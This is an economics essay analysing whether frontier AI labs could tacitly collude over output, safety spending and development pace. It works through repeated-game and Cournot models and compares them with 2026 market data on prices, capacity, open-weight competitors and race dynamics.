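# Tacit collusion among frontier AI labs over output and safety levels

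## What tacit collusion is and what AI labs could collude over

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms limit competition without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) uses the common example of two neighboring gasoline stations whose owners never speak to each other. One station raises its price well above the competitive level and the other matches it. Neither then undercuts the other, because both owners can see that a cut would return both stations to the old low price. Explicit collusion has the same aim, but the firms communicate to achieve it, exchanging assurances about what each will charge or produce, as members of a cartel do.

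Economists use the word "collusion" without implying wrongdoing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, points out that tacit collusion may involve no collusion in the legal sense. Economists still call it collusion because the resulting prices or quantities can look much like a cartel's.

The same logic could apply to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Each might sell less, spend a certain amount on safety or develop more slowly, and keep doing so only because it expects the others to stop if it does. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the labs in August 2026 to racing drivers under a caution flag, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. The comparison is also imperfect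 because race officials enforce a caution flag, whereas only the labs themselves would enforce tacit collusion.

Not all parallel restraint is tacit collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes Alaga and Schuett's proposal for labs to pause work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In one version the labs sign a contract to pause, which would be explicit collusion. In another they commit to nothing and pause because of public pressure. This is not quite tacit collusion either, since each lab fears the public's reaction rather than its rivals' next moves. The parties in all these cases are firms. AI agents learning to collude with one another is a separate problem, which *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) discuss.

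### What collusion needs

To collude, firms need a shared understanding of the restraint, a way to detect deviations (a firm breaking the restraint for its own gain), and a credible punishment for them. An older edition of the US merger guidelines lists much the same conditions in a section titled *Lessening of Competition Through Coordinated Interaction*.

It is hard for firms to reach a shared understanding without communicating, but it does happen. Asker and Nocke's *Collusion, mergers, and related antitrust issues* describes a study by Byrne and De Roos of gasoline stations in Perth, Australia. Before 2009, the BP chain raised its prices on various days of the week, but then it began making most of its increases on Wednesdays. By the middle of 2010, the next-largest chain, Caltex, was following on Thursdays, and BP gradually moved its own increases to Thursday so that it no longer lost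 a day's sales by going first. Eventually the market settled on an increase of 2 cents per liter every Thursday. Stations had to post their prices a day ahead on a government website, which was set up to help drivers find cheap fuel but also let the chains monitor one another.

This took years even though prices were publicly displayed. Asker and Nocke also report a laboratory experiment by Cooper and Kühn, in which pairs of players who could not communicate reached the high price less than 10% of the time, against more than 80% for pairs who could chat freely. The labs' problem looks harder than either of these, because nobody posts a number for "enough testing" as gas stations do for prices, and two labs could each believe they were following a common standard while interpreting it differently.

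Detection matters because rivals can only retaliate against what they notice. Ivaldi and colleagues set two requirements for punishment. The deviating firm's loss must outweigh its gain from deviating, and the other firms must still find it in their interest to retaliate once the deviation has happened. The simplest punishment is a return to ordinary competition, but some are harsher. In the European case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the vessels of a single targeted rival.

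Some competition authorities would call this list too strict. According to the International Competition Network's *Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025), some agencies do not ask whether firms can detect and deter deviations, because tacit coordination can occur even when they cannot. That may be right about how markets work, but restraint that survives without fear of retaliation must rest on something else, such as habit or shared caution, and calculations about retaliation cannot show how long it will last.

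### A two-lab example

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose every year between restraint and racing. The numbers below are invented yearly profits, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

If the labs meet only once, both race. If B restrains, A earns 14 by racing and 10 by restraining. If B races, A earns 6 by racing and 3 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so each earns 6 although both could have earned 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its Nash equilibrium when the game is played only once, meaning that each lab is doing what is best for itself given what the other does.

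Repetition changes the calculation. Let each lab follow a grim trigger, which means that it restrains until someone deviates and then races for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a lab puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. The two courses open to a lab are then worth:

- restrain forever: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- deviate now: 14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

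Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as profitable as deviation if 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5, the critical discount factor. The lecture notes *Collusion* give the general formula as the gain from deviating divided by the gap between the deviation profit and the one-shot profit. A lab that deviates gains an extra 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year, and at δ = 0.5 those later losses are worth exactly 4 today. With δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 50 and deviation 38. With δ = 0.3, deviation is worth more, at about 16.6 against 14.3.

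The punishment is credible because carrying it out is in A's own interest. Once B is racing, A earns 6 by racing and 3 by holding back. The weakness of the grim trigger is that it assumes neither lab will relent after a deviation. Both would still earn more by returning to restraint, and a lab that expects its rival to see this has less to fear from deviating.

The formula does not include the victim's profit of 3. That profit still matters to a lab that is unsure about its rival, because a lab that restrains itself alone earns half of what it would earn by racing.

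If a firm discounts the future only because money earns interest, Ivaldi and colleagues note, its discount factor is 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate. A threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, and real firms are more patient than that. Slow detection is one of two things that make the condition stricter. If the deviation goes unnoticed for two years, the deviating lab collects 14 twice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, and the critical discount factor rises to about 0.71.

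The other is the chance that there will be no next round. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), the shortened version of the report, includes a case in which an outside innovator may wipe out the incumbents in any period. Firms then discount future profits by the probability of surviving as well as by the interest rate. In the two-lab example, a discount factor of 0.9 with an even chance each year that the contest ends is equivalent to one of 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. This concern applies to AI labs. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, on some views, AI systems could be training more powerful successors on their own by the following summer. A lab that expected to win outright at that point would have little future profit to protect.

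Clearing the threshold makes restraint possible, but not necessarily likely. Two labs that each expect the other to race will race, however patient they are. Economic theory is little help in predicting whether a given industry will settle on restraint or racing.

### Output, safety level and pace

Firms can collude over more than price. The ICN also lists output, capacity, delays in releasing new technology, and reduced effort on innovation. Three choices matter most for AI labs.

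Output is how much AI service a lab supplies. It can be measured in tokens served (the word fragments labs use to measure and bill usage), customers admitted, or models released. Labs showed little restraint in releasing models in 2026. A tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 14 major models from OpenAI by 18 November, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta, with 12 of the 44 released in the six weeks before that date. Labs are sometimes much more restrictive about which customers they admit. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organizations that pass its verification or get access through an enterprise security product.

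Parallel conduct does little to prove collusion, as prices in the same month show. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its flagship, Claude Fable, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Tacit collusion would produce identical prices, but so would competition for the same customers. Telling the two apart would require knowing how far $40 lies above the one-shot price, and outsiders can only guess at the labs' costs.

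A lab's safety level is the staff, computing power and time it devotes to making a model safe and testing its safety. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company whose image-recognition model performs very well but has not yet been properly tested in real conditions. Afraid that a competitor will reach the market first, the company launches anyway and hopes that its limited in-house tests were enough. If the industry had been testing thoroughly until then, that launch would be a deviation. OpenAI argued that developers are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that competitors will do the same, which is close to the logic of the two-lab example. By the same logic, labs could also tacitly settle on a low safety level.

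Pace is how fast a lab advances the capability of its models. It depends on decisions such as when to start the next large training run and how much computing power to give it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models pace as a speed between zero (a pause) and one. Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing, which several lab chiefs called for in September 2026, means developing no faster than safety work allows. A lab can increase its pace without increasing its output by training a stronger model and keeping it in-house, where rivals may not see it. Pace also has no agreed unit. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed it as a yardstick for pacing.

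### Who gains from restraint

When firms jointly hold back output, customers usually lose. Prices rise, and the firms' extra profit comes from the customers who still buy. Others go without, even though they would have paid more than it cost to serve them, and the value of those sales is lost to everyone. Competition authorities therefore treat restraint on output with suspicion, and exceptions need a justification, such as harm that the output does to third parties.

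Restraint on pace can be different, because racing may endanger people outside the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the industry's most capable model is ahead of it, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends every firm's profits. A lab that pushes ahead keeps the extra revenue, but everyone shares the danger. The labs can remove that danger by jointly keeping capabilities from outpacing safety research. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, so if a disaster would also hurt the public, pacing would be worth more to society than to the labs.

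Real restraint on pace would protect people only if the hazard exists and grows as capability outruns safety, and if safety work continues at its own rate while the labs hold back, so that the extra time is useful. If either condition fails, slower development mostly means that customers wait longer for better models while established firms face less competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would have a similar effect, mainly protecting incumbents and their profits.

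### The labs in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest companies whose main business is frontier models. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue in late November at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. The frontier seems broader than the "two-horse race" it describes. Google, with its Gemini models, and Meta both released new models that autumn, and xAI competes as part of SpaceX after a merger that TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* describes. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, and Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) counts DeepSeek among the leading developers for its cheap open-weight models. Amazon and Microsoft now build their own models too, while Apple has chosen to base its models on Google's, as Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026) reports.

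Restraint is harder to sustain among more firms. In the simplest case in Ivaldi and colleagues' analysis, n identical firms sell the same product, and a firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market. The critical discount factor is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Price gaps also suggest that restraint would be hard to sustain. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, about a ninth of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their flagships. The products are not equal, but customers who find the cheaper model good enough can switch to it if the American labs hold back.

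## Holding back output: when restraint pays and when a lab gains by expanding

The threshold of 1 − 1/n applies to a market where a firm that undercuts its rivals can serve every customer at once. An AI lab cannot do that, because each additional customer uses computing power that the lab has to secure in advance. Quantity competition is a better starting point. In the standard Cournot model, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price then settles where customers will buy the total supply. Baumann, Charreire and Cosnita-Langlais (2019), in *Market collusion with joint harm and liability sharing*, point out that this model also covers firms that first build capacity and then compete on price. A lab does roughly this when it signs for data centers and sets its token prices later.

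### The quantity-setting model

Suppose n identical labs sell the same service and have no costs. The price is a − Q, where Q is the labs' total output and a is the most that any customer would pay. A lab that supplies q earns q(a − Q).

In the one-shot outcome, each lab takes the others' output as given. If the others supply R in total, the lab earns q(a − R − q), which is largest at q = (a − R)/2. All n labs reason this way, so R = (n − 1)q, and solving for q gives:

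- one-shot output a/(n + 1) per lab, price a/(n + 1), profit a²/(n + 1)²

Colluding labs instead maximize their joint profit, Q(a − Q), which peaks at Q = a/2. Split equally, that is:

- collusive output a/(2n) per lab, price a/2, profit a²/(4n)

A lab that deviates expects the others to go on supplying (n − 1)a/(2n) between them. Putting that figure in place of R gives:

- deviation output a(n + 1)/(4n), price a(n + 1)/(4n), profit a²(n + 1)²/(16n²)

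These profits go into the same formula for the critical discount factor as in the earlier two-lab example. Here a² cancels, so the size of the market makes no difference, and the fraction simplifies to

(n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

Baumann and colleagues get the same expression when the firms must also pay for harm, if that harm is proportional to output. The table shows each lab's output, with its profit in brackets, when a is 120.

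| Labs | One-shot | Collusive | Deviation | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 (1,600) | 30 (1,800) | 45 (2,025) | 0.529 |
| 3 | 30 (900) | 20 (1,200) | 40 (1,600) | 0.571 |
| 4 | 24 (576) | 15 (900) | 37.5 (1,406) | 0.610 |
| 5 | 20 (400) | 12 (720) | 36 (1,296) | 0.643 |

With two labs, the deviating lab gains 225 once and then loses 200 in every later period. With five, it gains 576 and then loses 320. More labs make restraint harder, but the threshold rises more slowly than under price competition, where it is 0.8 with five firms. A lab that expands lowers the price of everything it sells, so it gains less than a firm that can take the whole market with a tiny price cut. But retaliation is also milder, because every lab still earns a profit in the one-shot outcome. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of competition are hard to rank. In these numbers,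 the milder retaliation matters more with two labs, where the threshold is 0.529 against 0.5 under price competition, and the smaller gain from deviating matters more with three or more.

These thresholds apply to the most ambitious restraint, enforced by a fairly gentle punishment. If two labs settle for less restraint and each supply 35 instead of 30, each earns 1,750, which keeps three quarters of the gain from full collusion. A deviating lab would then earn only 1,806, and the critical discount factor falls to 0.27. Mild restraint is therefore much easier to sustain than full collusion, and it would also be much harder for an outsider to tell from competition.

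Baumann and colleagues work through a harsher punishment, in which every firm responds to a deviation by flooding the market for one period and then returns to restraint. If any firm refuses to join in, the flooding continues for another period. In the two-lab example, each lab would supply 50, the price would drop to 20, and each would earn 1,000 for that period instead of 1,800. The critical discount factor becomes (n + 1)²/(16n), or 0.28 for two labs and 0.45 for five. This scheme avoids the grim trigger's main weakness, because nobody has to race forever. But the labs would all have to understand, without discussing it, that a sudden glut was a punishment and would soon end. They would also need enough idle computing power to create the glut.

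### Growth and the risk of being overtaken

A yearly discount factor of 0.9 would clear every threshold in the table, so impatience alone is unlikely to stop labs from restraining output. What they expect to happen to the market matters more. If profits grow by a fraction g each period, and there is a chance h that a lab's market position ends, then next period's profit is worth

effective discount factor = δ × (1 + g) × (1 − h)

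relative to this period's. Two periods ahead, the growth and survival factors both apply twice, and so on, so the effective discount factor simply replaces δ in the earlier comparison. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two effects separately, and multiplying them assumes that growth and survival are independent.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per year and no growth, two labs can sustain full restraint as long as h, the yearly chance of losing their position, is below 41%, and five labs can as long as it is below 29%. If profits double every year, those limits rise to 71% and 64%. With fast growth and a small h, the effective discount factor can exceed 1. Future profits would then always outweigh the gain from deviating, but only if the labs expected the growth to continue indefinitely.

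This market has grown fast. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August, and Parekh puts it at $81 billion in late November, an increase of up to a quarter in about three months. Some of that increase may have come from rivals rather than from a larger market, and revenue is not profit. Even so, labs probably expect the market to be much larger next year, which favors restraint.

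Fast growth can also make collusion harder. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the European Commission has tended to treat growth as an obstacle to collusion, which they suggest is because growing markets attract new firms. Temporary booms also make collusion harder, because a firm gains most from deviating when sales are high, and the retaliation comes after they return to normal. In their example, two firms compete on price and demand is randomly high or low. Swings of 50% in either direction raise the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.6. A lab that thought AI spending was near its peak would have a similar reason to sell as much as possible now.

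The chance of losing the market is much harder to estimate. One possible indicator is how often the best model changes. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen more models had held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. If losing the lead meant losing the market, and a leader had an even chance of losing it every seven weeks, its chance of lasting a year would be under 1%. Even with only two labs, profits would then have to grow about a hundredfold every year to make full restraint worthwhile.

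Epoch AI's count of lead changes would greatly overstate the danger of falling behind, because it tracks models rather than companies and counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Similarly, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro and was then replaced by GPT-5 Pro, all from OpenAI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as faster. A lab that falls slightly behind for two months keeps most of its customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously even though each has at times trailed a competitor.

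The relevant risk is a breakthrough big enough to drive a lab out of the market, and benchmark rankings are a poor guide to how likely that is. Ivaldi and colleagues nevertheless think collusion is unlikely to be a significant concern in any market driven by innovation. Their reasoning applies to the labs, but it depends on the labs' own beliefs about a breakthrough, even if outsiders think their fears are exaggerated.

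### Other conditions in the AI market

Adding labs makes collusion only slightly harder. Going from two labs to five raises the threshold from 0.529 to 0.643, still well below 0.9. Differences between the labs are probably a bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a widely used index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. A firm with a better product or lower costs gains more customers when it deviates and has less to fear from retaliation. It might join in if the others let it have a larger share of the market, but labs that cannot talk to each other would struggle to settle on unequal shares.

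Labs can also differ in patience. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two patient firms compete on price with a third, the "maverick", which cares more about the short term. If the patient firms' discount factor is 0.8, each will collude for a market share as small as 20%. That leaves up to 60% for the maverick, which is enough to keep it colluding only if its discount factor is at least 0.4. A lab that urgently needed cash, or that expected to build a decisive system soon, could have a discount factor below 0.4, in which case no division of the market would keep every firm colluding.

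Entry weakens restraint by making future collusive profits less certain. If two firms are colluding and an entrant appears half the time, sells at the competitive price and then leaves, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Few companies can afford to enter at the top of the AI market, but many have entered just below it. In the autumn of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Moonshot and Mistral both released powerful models that anyone could download. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two American entrants, one of which, Reflection, launched with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

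Differences in what the products do, rather than how good they are, have no clear effect on collusion. A customer who has built software around one lab's model is harder for a rival to win over, so a lab gains less by deviating, but retaliation also does less damage. Differentiation more clearly makes deviations harder to define. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would break the spirit of tacit collusion on price. Usage resets raise a similar problem for AI labs. Cloutier and colleagues mention that labs were "doling out" these resets, which give subscribers a fresh allowance before the old one has expired and so cut the effective price without changing the listed one.

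Labs can respond to each other's prices faster than to each other's capacity. They can change token prices within days, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's November prices about a week after Anthropic cut them. Data center orders are large and infrequent, so a lab that secretly ordered extra capacity could keep its advantage for a long time before its rivals caught up. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which buys vaccines in bulk so that manufacturers compete less often and each contract is more tempting to win. Capacity is also difficult to reverse, although this matters less when demand is growing, since firms keep building and can retaliate with their next project.

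Labs do not have unlimited capacity to deviate with, either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Shortages affect restraint in two opposite ways, because a lab without spare computing power can neither take many customers from its rivals nor punish them by flooding the market. In the two-lab example, let each lab have a fixed maximum output:

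| Maximum output per lab | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 45 or more | 0.529 |
| 40 | 0.500 |
| 35 | 0.714 |
| 30 | no restraint needed |

Limiting each lab's computing capacity to 40 slightly reduces the temptation to expand and leaves the punishment for expanding unchanged. A limit of 35 weakens the punishment so much that restraint becomes harder to sustain. At 30, both labs sell everything they can and the price is 60, so a severe computing shortage can produce the collusive price without any collusion. Shortages that hit some labs harder than others more clearly make restraint harder, because a lab with spare capacity can expand while the others can't respond.

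### Labs outside the arrangement

All of this assumes that every lab takes part. Suppose instead that five equal labs compete, with a = 120, and four of them restrain output while the fifth maximizes its own profit. The four act like a single firm facing one rival, so they supply 40 in total and the outsider supplies 40. The price rises from 20 to 40, but each of the four has cut its output from 20 to 10, so it earns 400, the same as before. The outsider's profit rises from 400 to 1,600.

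Restraint by only some of the labs is even less profitable when there are fewer labs. If two out of three restrain, those two earn 800 each instead of 900. With one outsider, restraint is profitable only if at least five labs take part. Even then it is fragile, because the critical discount factor for five insiders and one outsider is 0.907 under Baumann and colleagues' formula for partial collusion.

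That example assumes the outsider's product is as good as everyone else's. Most of the developers likely to stay outside an arrangement among the leading American labs sell something weaker and cheaper, often an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such a model limits the price that the leading labs can charge. In the earlier case of two labs with a = 120, if the open model is almost free and every customer values the frontier model at 50 more per unit, the labs can charge at most about 50, which is less than the collusive price of 60 but more than the one-shot price of 40. If the frontier model is worth only 40 more, they gain nothing by holding back output.

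Customers do not report how much more they would pay for a frontier model, so the capability gap between frontier and open-weight models has to serve as a rough substitute. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier frontier. In an earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different method and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

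These figures may overstate the performance of open models. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and that leading labs do not always release their best models. The difference between private and public benchmarks could also explain some of the contradictory news from the autumn. PYMNTS reported that the gap had narrowed and that Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. But Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that labs could not train on most of the test, and Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks.

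The gap also varies by task. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In coding, Cloutier and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. They also reported that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Labs that held back on ordinary coding work would therefore lose many customers. They could hold back the most dangerous cyber capabilities for longer, since outsiders have less to offer there.

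Open-weight developers are difficult to retaliate against. Once they publish a model, they cannot take it back, and any company with enough chips can keep selling it. A price war could shrink those companies' margins but would not remove the model from the market. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, so some customers could avoid buying tokens altogether.

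Governments and the leading labs can weaken these outsiders, which makes restraint easier even when that is not the aim. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could now reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and labs such as Anthropic have made their models harder to distill, or use as training data for a rival model. That lag is still a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests a shorter one. If the lag did reach nine months, the leading labs would have considerably more freedom to hold back output together.

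### Does the market look collusive?

Falling prices are the most obvious evidence against collusion, but they don't rule it out, because even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. Epoch AI read the decline in token prices up to 2025 as a sign of both a more competitive market and greater efficiency, and PYMNTS reported further cuts by the Chinese labs DeepSeek and MiniMax in the autumn of 2026. How much of a cost saving labs pass on depends on how much they compete. With linear demand, as in the model, and a constant cost per token, fully colluding labs pass on half of any saving, and n competing labs pass on n/(n + 1) of it. If costs fell by $6 per million tokens, the price would fall by $3 under full collusion, $4 with two competing labs and $5 with five.

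Anthropic's November price cut of $10 per million output tokens would fit a cost saving of $20 under full collusion or $15 under competition between two labs, and nobody outside the company knows which figure is closer to the actual saving. Better quality and a shortage of computing power could both explain why American labs charge much more than Chinese ones, so that price gap isn't decisive evidence of collusion either.

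Volume is more informative, because labs colluding over capacity would build less of it, since plentiful computing power would later push prices down. Epoch AI found instead that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Much of that capacity serves purposes other than frontier models, and the cloud companies are not the same firms as the labs, but this much building is hard to reconcile with a successful effort to keep AI scarce. The frequent model releases of 2026 are further evidence against such an effort.

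On balance, the few leading labs seem to be competing rather than colluding, with computing power in short supply and cheaper outsiders a few months behind. The evidence against collusion is stronger for volume than for price, because mild restraint on price would be very hard to detect without cost data. Collusion would look more likely if computing power became plentiful and several labs left theirs idle while prices stayed the same.

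## Colluding over safety levels: to spend less or to spend more

Labs that collude over output want to supply less at a higher price, but collusion over safety could raise or lower safety spending. Labs could hold one another to more testing than any would do alone, or they could all do less, each trusting the others not to compete for customers on safety. Which happens depends on who benefits when one lab makes its model safer.

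### Two opposing forces

An invented illustration, not taken from the literature, can separate the two possibilities. Labs 1 and 2 choose safety levels s₁ and s₂. The yearly profit of lab i, whose rival is lab j, is

B(s₁ + s₂) + b(sᵢ − sⱼ) − sᵢ²/2

B is what each lab gains from one more unit of safety at either lab, for example because an accident at one would bring tighter rules for both. For each unit by which a lab is safer than its rival, it wins customers worth b, and the rival loses the same amount. The last term is the cost of safety work, which rises faster the more a lab does.

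A lab deciding alone gains B + b from another unit of safety, which costs it sᵢ, so it chooses a safety level of B + b. Two labs maximizing their joint profit ignore b, because one lab's gain is the other's loss, but they count B twice, because both receive it, and choose 2B. Collusion therefore raises safety if B is larger than b and lowers it if B is smaller.

| | Safety, one-shot | Safety, colluding | Profit, one-shot | Profit, colluding | Profit, deviating |
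|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 3, b = 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| B = 1, b = 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The one-shot safety level is 4 in both rows, so knowing how much safety work the labs do when they compete is not enough to tell whether collusion would raise or lower it.

A deviating lab cuts its safety level from 6 to 4 when B = 3, and raises it from 2 to 4 when b = 3. Either way it gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later year, so the critical discount factor is 0.5. The factor is the same for any values of B and b, because the one-time gain and the yearly loss both equal (B − b)²/2. Collusion to spend less on safety is therefore as easy to sustain as collusion to spend more. As with output, modest collusion is easier to sustain. Labs that move only halfway from B + b to 2B need a discount factor of 0.25, and they keep three quarters of the extra profit.

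Adding labs can make collusion raise safety instead of cutting it. If b depends on how a lab compares with the average of its rivals, n colluding labs choose nB, while a lab deciding alone still chooses B + b. With B = 1 and b = 3, two colluding labs cut safety from 4 to 2, but five would raise it from 4 to 5, because each lab on its own ignores the benefit to the four others. The critical discount factor stays at 0.5. This all assumes that the harm an accident does to each lab doesn't depend on the number of labs.

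The labs' profits also leave out harm to the public. Suppose each unit of safety prevents E worth of that harm. Leaving aside what customers gain, the best safety level is then 2B + E. With B = 1, b = 3 and E = 4, the best level is 6, while competing labs choose 4 and colluding labs choose 2. Competition would provide too little safety, and collusion would provide even less.

### What customers pay for

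Some evidence from outside AI suggests that customers reward responsible producers. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, cite a Nielsen survey in which 55% of online consumers across 60 countries said they would pay more for products from companies committed to a positive social and environmental impact. They also describe an agreement among Dutch supermarkets to replace regular chicken with chicken raised in better conditions. The competition authority accepted that shoppers would pay extra for the better chicken, but concluded that the agreement would not benefit them on balance.

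Survey answers are weak evidence of what people buy, and chicken is very different from AI. The case for b is stronger where a model's failures hurt the customer. A bank or hospital that relies on a model bears the losses from many of the model's mistakes, so it has good reason to pay for reliability. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other people from misusing the same model, and it may find them a nuisance. The market for Anthropic's less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that some customers want fewer safeguards.

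So b is probably positive for reliability and close to zero, or negative, for some safeguards against misuse. Colluding labs would then be more likely to spend less on reliability and more on those safeguards.

### When one lab's accident hurts all of them

The simplest argument that labs would collude to spend more on safety is that a large enough disaster would harm every lab. UChicago Harris (2026), summarizing research by two of its economists and a co-author, notes that causing a catastrophe is bad for business, but that the consequences fall on every firm.

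Schinkel and Spiegel suggest that customers may hear that firms in an industry have invested in better practices without knowing which ones, and that pressure groups may then leave the whole industry alone. After a smaller accident at one lab, the same confusion could hurt the others if the public blames "AI" and not that particular company.

An accident with one lab's model can also be evidence about its rivals' models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes two firms whose models tend to share flaws because they rest on similar technology. Suppose that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that the correlation between the two is 0.5, and that internal tests catch half of all unsafe models. Under the paper's formulas, a lab whose model passes its tests estimates an 11% chance that the model is unsafe. If its rival's model then turns out to be unsafe,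 that estimate rises to 43%, even though the lab's own model hasn't changed. Customers and regulators could reason in the same way.

With no correlation, the estimate would stay at 11% and the accident could even benefit rivals. In the same model, a firm whose product proves unsafe leaves the market, and a rival with a safe product takes all of it. How much an accident hurts competitors therefore depends on how similar people believe the labs' AI models are. Frontier labs train their own models but use broadly similar methods, so some shared damage seems likely, but none of these papers measures B or b for AI labs.

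### Racing to be first

Models of an AI race usually assume that safety work slows a lab down and attracts no customers. This is equivalent to making b negative, so in these models joint restraint can only increase safety. They can show how competition erodes safety, but not whether labs might collude to spend less on it.

An early example is the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. A lab can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. The winner's safety level then determines whether there is a disaster, and a disaster leaves every lab with nothing. If there is none, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is the cost of losing. With n equally placed labs, each can expect

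(chance of no disaster) × [1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n]

The part in square brackets stays the same if all the labs become equally more careful, so they would all gain from the extra care. But a lab that cuts corners alone improves its odds of winning, and its rivals have the same incentive to cut corners.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add a model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, as reported by UChicago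 Harris, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the danger on one side of the critical size and raises it on the other. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are most likely to help when there are few firms, which can then do more safety work while also developing faster.

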